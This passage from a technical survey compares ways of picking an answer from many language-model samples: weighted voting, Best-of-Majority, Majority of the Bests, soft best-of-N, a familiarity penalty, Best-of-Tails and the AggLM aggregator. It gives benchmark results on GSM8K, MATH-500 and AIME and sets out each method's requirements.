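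The researchers proved that, given enough samples, CGES settles on the correct answer if that answer's probability times its average weight is greater than the same product for every wrong answer. This is the condition for weighted voting from the start of this section, with the new weights in place of raw scores. It can hold even when the scores are not accurate probabilities.

Using scores from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model, CGES scored 94.9% on GSM8K with an average of 1.25 samples, while a vote over 16 samples scored 94.2%. On MATH-500, CGES averaged 2.88 samples and scored 0.4 points higher than the vote. CGES usually accepted the first response on GSM8K, so the reward model could seldom promote a rare mistake over a correct answer. This fits the argument that selecting from many samples causes much of the accuracy loss on easy questions. The reported savings in samples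 are somewhat optimistic, though, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing which ones matched the vote's accuracy.

The same reward model did badly on harder questions. On the 2024 AIME, with a DeepSeek generator that reasons at length, CGES scored 66.7% and voting 77.3%, a difference of about three problems. CGES also scored 4.8 points below voting on GPQA Diamond and 3.8 below it on a broad multiple-choice test. The researchers attribute these losses to questions unlike the reward model's training data. Versions of CGES that instead used the generator's own token probabilities stayed within 0.6 points of voting's average over the five test sets and used fewer than half the samples.

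### The missing pass rate

The ideal weight depends on each question's pass rate, which a real system has to estimate. Kuang and colleagues estimated it with the average reward-model score, after adjusting the scores on their calibration questions. They used the same questions to estimate the score distributions of correct and wrong responses, then put both estimates into the formula for the optimal weight. On MATH with Qwen-PRM-7B, this method averaged 60.2%, while the logit form, which has only one number to choose, averaged 63.3%.

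To find out what was going wrong, they replaced the estimates with true values. In this experiment, the full method averaged 58.5% accuracy with Qwen-PRM-7B. Giving it each question's true pass rate raised accuracy to 62.4%, giving it the true score distributions instead raised it to 62.6%, and giving it both raised it to 65.8%. Across the five reward models, the true pass rate alone raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 points.

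The researchers also trained a model to predict the best weights for each question, but it failed to generalise. Estimating the pass rate from the reward model can also backfire. If the reward model overrates a common wrong answer, the estimate is too high, and the formula gives every vote more weight, which helps the wrong answer win.

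## Methods that restrict or replace the highest-score rule

Weighted voting protects accuracy on easy questions by counting every response. Several other methods still choose by score but limit the effect of any one overrated response. They drop rare answers, repeat the selection many times, randomise the choice or subtract a penalty from suspicious scores. Another approach, which takes more compute, has a second language model read the candidates and write the answer.

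### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues proposed Best-of-Majority, which discards every final answer whose share of the samples falls below a threshold α and returns the highest-scored answer among the rest. A threshold of zero gives ordinary selection by score, while above one half only the majority answer can remain. In the ten-sample example, a threshold of 15% removes the overrated answer 9, which makes up 10% of the samples, so the method returns 12.

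Like Li and colleagues, the researchers expect reward models to be least reliable on responses the generator rarely writes. Their method ignores answers rarer than a threshold α, so when α is fixed, the earlier limit on a score error no longer grows with N. That limit is √(ε²/α), where ε² is the mean squared error.

Let p be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer, and let ε_opt be the reward model's error on that answer. If the threshold is 3p/4, the regret of Best-of-Majority is at most

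ε_opt + 2√(ε²/p) + (5/p)e^(−pN/32)

The proof shows that, with enough samples, the observed shares are close to the true probabilities. The correct answer then passes the threshold, which removes every answer with a probability below p/4. Any wrong answer that beats the correct one therefore has a probability of at least p/4, so its score can be too high by at most 2√(ε²/p). The last term accounts for the chance that the observed shares are not close to the true probabilities.

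More samples never weaken this guarantee, because N appears only in the last term, which shrinks as N grows. With ε² = 0.01 and a pass rate of 90%, the middle term is 0.21 for any number of samples, and the last term falls from 0.15 at 128 samples to 0.004 at 256. The guarantee is uninformative on very hard questions, because at a pass rate of 4% or less the middle term alone is at least 1, the largest possible regret.

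Di and colleagues also proved that no selection method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor when the correct answer has a probability of at most one half.

The recommended threshold depends on the pass rate, which is unknown in a real system. At a pass rate of 90%, the threshold is 67.5%, which only a majority answer can meet, so following the theory on easy questions amounts to majority voting. At a pass rate of 2%, it is 1.5%. No single threshold suits both easy and hard questions, but the experiments used the same threshold for every question in a test set.

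The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with one submitted answer. The generator was again Qwen3-4B and the reward model was again the smaller AceMath, with 500 samples per question (2,000 on GSM8K).

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 36.7 | 82.7 |
| Best-of-N (average score per answer) | 83.6 | 53.3 | 83.6 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.3% | 86.0 | 56.7 | 85.3 |
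| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.7% | 86.6 | 56.7 | 85.9 |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4 | 50.0 | 86.2 |

On MATH-500, the best threshold beats voting by one percentage point, or five questions out of 500. The researchers compared thresholds on the test questions themselves, so this lead is probably somewhat inflated. The other thresholds they tried scored between 0.4 points below voting and 0.4 points above it.

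The lowest threshold, 0.3%, is more informative about why best-of-N fails. With 500 samples, it removes only answers that appear once, and this raised accuracy by 2.4 points, most of the 2.8-point gap between best-of-N and voting. Answers that appeared once therefore caused most of the loss in this experiment, but this does not necessarily show that the reward model favours them. The method ranks answers by average score, and an average over one response varies more than an average over many, so these answers would often rank first by chance.

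The threshold can also discard a correct answer. On AIME 2024, Best-of-Majority with the 1.5% threshold that worked best on MATH-500 solved one problem fewer than best-of-N. When each method could submit ten answers, best-of-N solved 22 of the 30 problems and Best-of-Majority with the same threshold solved 18, so the threshold must have removed the correct answer on at least four.

The GSM8K percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 341, so the test probably used only part of GSM8K. That part may have been hard, since voting did worse on it than on MATH-500. The 3.5-point lead over voting is therefore weak evidence about easy questions.

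On AIME 2024, Best-of-Majority held roughly steady from 100 to 2,000 samples, while best-of-N declined. At 100 samples, Best-of-Majority needed a higher threshold, 1.5% instead of 0.5%, because an answer that appears once in 100 samples already exceeds 0.5%.

### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N can return different answers to the same question when the generator draws new samples. Suppose it returns the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. A single run is wrong 60% of the time, but the correct answer is the most common result, so a vote over a thousand fresh runs would almost certainly select it.

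Rakhsha and colleagues built Majority of the Bests on this idea. A thousand fresh runs would take far too much compute, so the method reuses the N responses it already has. It draws m of them at random, with replacement, and records the answer with the highest score. After repeating this thousands of times, it returns the answer it recorded most often. Statisticians call this kind of resampling bootstrapping.

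A formula gives the result without any actual resampling. If the responses are ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest (N), the response at rank k wins a resample with probability

(k/N)^m − ((k − 1)/N)^m

An answer's chance of winning is the sum of these probabilities over all responses that give that answer. The method is therefore a weighted vote in which the weights depend only on rank. In the ten-sample example with m = 3, the overrated response ending in 9 has rank 10 and gets 27.1%. The seven responses ending in 12 have ranks 3 to 9 and together get 72.1%, so 12 wins.

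The result depends heavily on the resample size, m. With m = 1, every response has the same weight, so the method is plain voting. With m = 10 in the same example, the 9 gets 65% and wins. In general, when m = N, the top-scored response appears in about 63% of resamples and wins each of those, so the method always agrees with best-of-N.

Rakhsha and colleagues therefore keep m much smaller than N. One version sets m to the square root of N. Another tries a series of sizes, each three-quarters of the one before, and picks the one at which the winners' shares change least from one size to the next. Both came close to the best fixed m in their tests.

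With 128 samples and m = 11, the top-scored response has only 8.3% of the total weight. Eight responses with the same wrong answer are sure to win only if they take the top eight places, which an isolated mistake on an easy question can't do. Unlike in Best-of-Majority, a rare correct answer can still be selected, but its few responses also have limited weight. Two correct responses in the top two places have 15.9% of the weight between them and would lose to a wrong answer with 60 copies spread through the ranking.

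Majority of the Bests takes the most common winner, which also makes some failures certain. Rakhsha and colleagues show this with a true-or-false question on which the reward model adds exponentially distributed noise with mean s to a true score of 1 or 0. With unlimited samples, best-of-N multiplies the generator's odds of being right by e^(1/s). Suppose the generator is right 40% of the time, so voting always fails. If s is 2, best-of-N is right 52% of the time, so Majority of the Bests is always right. If s is 3, best-of-N is right 48% of the time, so Majority of the Bests is always wrong.

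The experiments covered five question sets, three generators and two reward models, with 128 samples per question. The table shows some of the results with GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Generator and test set | Majority voting | Best-of-128 | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 66.4 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 60.7 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
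| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 87.2 | 77.8 | 90.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 78.5 |

Rakhsha and colleagues report an improvement over best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations, but their detailed results show 23 gains, two ties and five losses of at most 0.9 points each. All the ties and losses were on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On MATH-500, the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points.

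The comparison with voting is more relevant to easy questions and more favourable. The version that chooses m automatically beat majority voting in all 30 combinations, including the six on GSM8K. It also beat voting in all 15 combinations with a newer reward model from Skywork. Many of the leads are within the margin of error, but a method that lost on easy questions would be unlikely to win so consistently.

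Weighted voting usually did slightly worse than Majority of the Bests, and on CommonsenseQA it sometimes did much worse. GRM's negative scores are a likely reason, and using ranks instead of scores avoids that problem. With the Skywork reward model, whose scores were evidently better suited to being added together, weighted voting beat Majority of the Bests in 5 of the 15 combinations.

Rakhsha and colleagues also sorted multiple-choice mathematics questions by pass rate and by how often the reward model ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. Majority of the Bests gained most over best-of-N where both rates were fairly high but not near perfect. It did worst relative to best-of-N where the generator was rarely right but the reward model was accurate. In that case, choosing among 128 responses makes better use of the reward model than choosing among a smaller resample.

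### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N chooses a response at random but favours high scores. If response i has score rᵢ, the method returns it with probability

exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

The parameter β sets how strongly the score affects the choice. At β = 0 the method picks a sample at random, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the ten-sample example, β = 10 gives a 54% chance of choosing the overrated answer, 9, and a 45% chance of choosing the correct answer, 12. At β = 5 the chances are 29% and 66%.

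Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analysed how this changes the risk of overoptimisation. For scores between 0 and 1, they proved that the KL divergence between the selected responses and the generator's own distribution is at most

log[N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−β))]

Soft best-of-N restricts how strongly it selects, even when N is very large, because the limit on its divergence never exceeds β. Under ordinary best-of-N, the divergence keeps growing with the logarithm of N.

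With unlimited samples, the upper bound on regret includes the term log(C)/β, where C is the inverse of the probability that the generator writes one of the best responses. This term falls as β rises, because a higher β makes the choice less random. Another term depends on the reward model's error and rises with β, because large errors then count for more. An intermediate β can therefore give a smaller upper bound than best-of-N when the reward model is poor, but best-of-N has the smaller bound when the reward model is perfect.

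Aminian and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model as the generator and a language model judging the results. They first replaced each score with its percentile among 256 responses to the same prompt. With a weak reward model, the responses chosen by best-of-N became less harmless at large N, and softening the highest-score rule reduced the decline. The effect was small. Average scores with that reward model all stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

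This remedy suits open-ended text better than easy questions with short answers. Lowering β moves the choice towards a random sample rather than a vote. In the ten-sample example, no value of β gives 12 much more than a 72% chance, whereas voting always returns it. Returning the answer with the largest total probability would fix this, but that would be a form of weighted voting. In experiments by Di and colleagues, Best-of-Majority consistently did better than soft best-of-N on MATH-500.

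### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues lower a response's score when it looks unfamiliar, an approach called pessimism because it assumes the worst about uncertain scores. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the internal features that the reward model computes for ordinary responses from the generator. The predictor should be accurate on similar responses and inaccurate on unusual ones. The adjusted score is

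r − λ‖P − T‖²

where r is the reward model's score, T is its vector of internal features, P is the predictor's estimate of that vector, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The method returns the response with the highest adjusted score. Training the predictor requires questions and sampled responses but no correct answers.

The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, then used it on all three test sets. These are the accuracies at 512 samples, where overoptimisation had hurt plain best-of-N most.

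| Choice based on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined score also beat the reward model's best accuracy across all sample counts (79.3%). The combined score's accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

Choosing the most familiar response without looking at its score beat the reward model on every set. On the two harder sets, adding the score back made the results worse. On GSM8K, the best balance also relied mostly on the penalty. Accuracy at 512 samples rose from 71.2% with a penalty share of 0 (score only) to 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1 (penalty only).

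This is good evidence that unfamiliar responses cause much of the harm, but some responses may be unfamiliar only because of their format. The penalty moved the wrong laundry solution, which lacked the required answer line, from first to 996th out of 1,000, and the short correct solution, which had that line, from 976th to first. Accuracy on MATH-500 was very low under every rule, so formatting may have affected those results too.

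When the researchers trained the predictor to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy at a penalty share of 0.8 dropped from 81.0% to 74.9%. A bigger predictor reproduced the features more accurately but made selection worse, because it also learned to reproduce the features of unusual responses and so no longer flagged them.

### Adjusting to the top of the score distribution

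A fixed amount of caution can be too much for some questions and too little for others. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it separately for each question. They start from two existing rules that choose randomly in proportion to a weight. Soft best-of-N uses weights that rise exponentially with the score. A more cautious rule from Huang and colleagues uses weights that rise only linearly. Best-of-Tails covers both, and everything in between, with the weight

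w = [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight e^(r/λ). At α = 2, it becomes the linear weight 1 + r/λ. Lower values of λ again make scores affect the choice more strongly.

The method sets α from the highest scores, after rescaling all scores to lie between 0 and 1. It takes the top K scores, with K near the square root of N, and measures how much closer to 1 they are than the next score down:

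κ = (1/K) Σ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)]

Then α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value, such as the median κ over all questions. A high κ, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, makes the choice more cautious. Their analysis suggests that extreme scores are then more likely to mislead. When high scores are very rare, a linear weight barely favours them, so the method moves towards the exponential weight.

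In the ten-sample example, the top three scores are 0.93, 0.80 and 0.75, and the next is 0.72, which gives κ = 0.61. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.86, close to the cautious end. If λ is 0.1, the overrated answer 9 has a 14% chance of selection and the correct answer 12 has a 73% chance. Soft best-of-N with the same λ (β = 10) gave them chances of 54% and 45%.

Hsu and colleagues tested three generators of up to 7 billion parameters with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, using up to 1,024 samples. As the number of samples grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically gained accuracy and then lost it, while the cautious rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than the cautious rule and avoided the later decline. They found the same pattern on written instructions, with another reward model judging the responses.

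A weakness of this approach is that κ depends only on the scores. One outstanding correct solution to a hard question could produce the same κ as one overrated mistake on an easy question, and the method would be equally cautious in both cases. The researchers add that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, that scores that form several clusters can distort it, and that the formula for α is a heuristic.

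Best-of-Tails, soft best-of-N and the familiarity penalty were all designed to improve on best-of-N. Their main experiments leave out majority voting, so they don't show whether any of the methods closes the gap on easy questions.

### A model that reads the candidates

Zhao and colleagues replaced the score with a language model, AggLM, that reads eight solutions and writes a final one. It can adopt a solution it judges correct, fix a wrong one or combine parts of several. Because it writes its own answer, coverage doesn't limit its accuracy. On one contest problem where all eight solutions were wrong, it derived the correct answer, 510.

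AggLM started as Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers took about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers, sampled 128 solutions to each from the same model and divided them into sets of eight. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For each set, the model made eight attempts at a final answer, and training made the successful attempts more likely than the failed ones.

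The model learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts, so it learns nothing from a set if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. The mix of sets therefore matters. Zhao and colleagues called a set easy if its most common answer was correct and hard if it was wrong. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, using solutions from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode.

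| Easy sets per 100 hard sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 10 | 46.4 |
| 20 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all available) | 43.0 |
| (No training) | 41.5 |
| (Majority voting) | 42.4 |

When training includes every easy set, the model can earn the reward most of the time by copying the most common answer, so it gets less practice at finding a correct minority answer. Training on only hard sets makes successes rare. It may also teach the model to distrust majorities in general, because the most common answer in these sets is always wrong and the model never loses a reward by rejecting it. Five easy sets per 100 hard ones were enough to remove most of the loss.

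The final version used one easy set for every two hard ones. It beat majority voting on all four contests with each of the three generators.

| Generator | Single sample | Majority voting | Untrained aggregator | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no thinking | 7.9 | 12.4 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 33.0 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 57.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 68.9 | 74.1 |

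The result for Qwen3-8B is the most impressive, because AggLM is much smaller than that generator and wasn't trained on its solutions. On the same solutions, the AceMath reward models lost to voting. Extra mathematics training doesn't explain the gain, because training the generator itself on the same problems raised its single-sample average only from 33.0% to 34.5%.

The result without thinking is less impressive than it looks, because AggLM reasons at length before answering and that generator did not. In thinking mode, the untrained model could get 33.0% by solving each problem once from scratch, while AggLM got 19.9% by reading eight weak solutions.

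AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes. When most of the eight solutions agreed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The vote is usually right in those cases, so there is little to gain, and the easy training sets reward the model for keeping a correct majority answer. When the solutions agree on a wrong answer, AggLM's input contains little that suggests a different one. Matching the vote is still better than what the reward models did on many easy questions, although the comparison between AggLM and voting used contest problems and sorted them by agreement, not pass rate.

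AggLM used about 3,000 to 3,800 tokens to write the final solution, roughly a third of what the generator used for one solution. It also processed all eight solutions as input. On three of the four contests, AggLM with eight solutions was more accurate than voting with sixteen.

### What each method requires

| Method | Must match final answers? | Extra training data | Main setting | Extra computation |
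|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Majority | Yes | None | Frequency threshold | Almost none |
| Majority of the Bests | Yes | None | Resample size, set automatically | Almost none |
| Soft best-of-N | No | None | β | Almost none |
| Familiarity penalty | No | Questions without answers | λ | A small network for each response |
| Best-of-Tails | No | None | λ, κ₀ and K | Almost none |
| AggLM | No | Questions with known answers | Mix of easy and hard sets | One more written solution |

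For short answers, Majority of the Bests is the easiest to adopt. It needs no labelled questions, works with scores on any scale and has the most consistent record against voting. Best-of-Majority takes just as little compute and can skip scoring the answers it discards, but it requires choosing a threshold, and the best value differed between MATH-500 and AIME.

Soft best-of-N, the familiarity penalty and Best-of-Tails also work on essays and advice, where majority voting is impossible. Their settings still need tuning, which usually requires a trusted judge or some questions with known answers. AggLM could in principle be used on open-ended text, but its training needs a program that can check answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.
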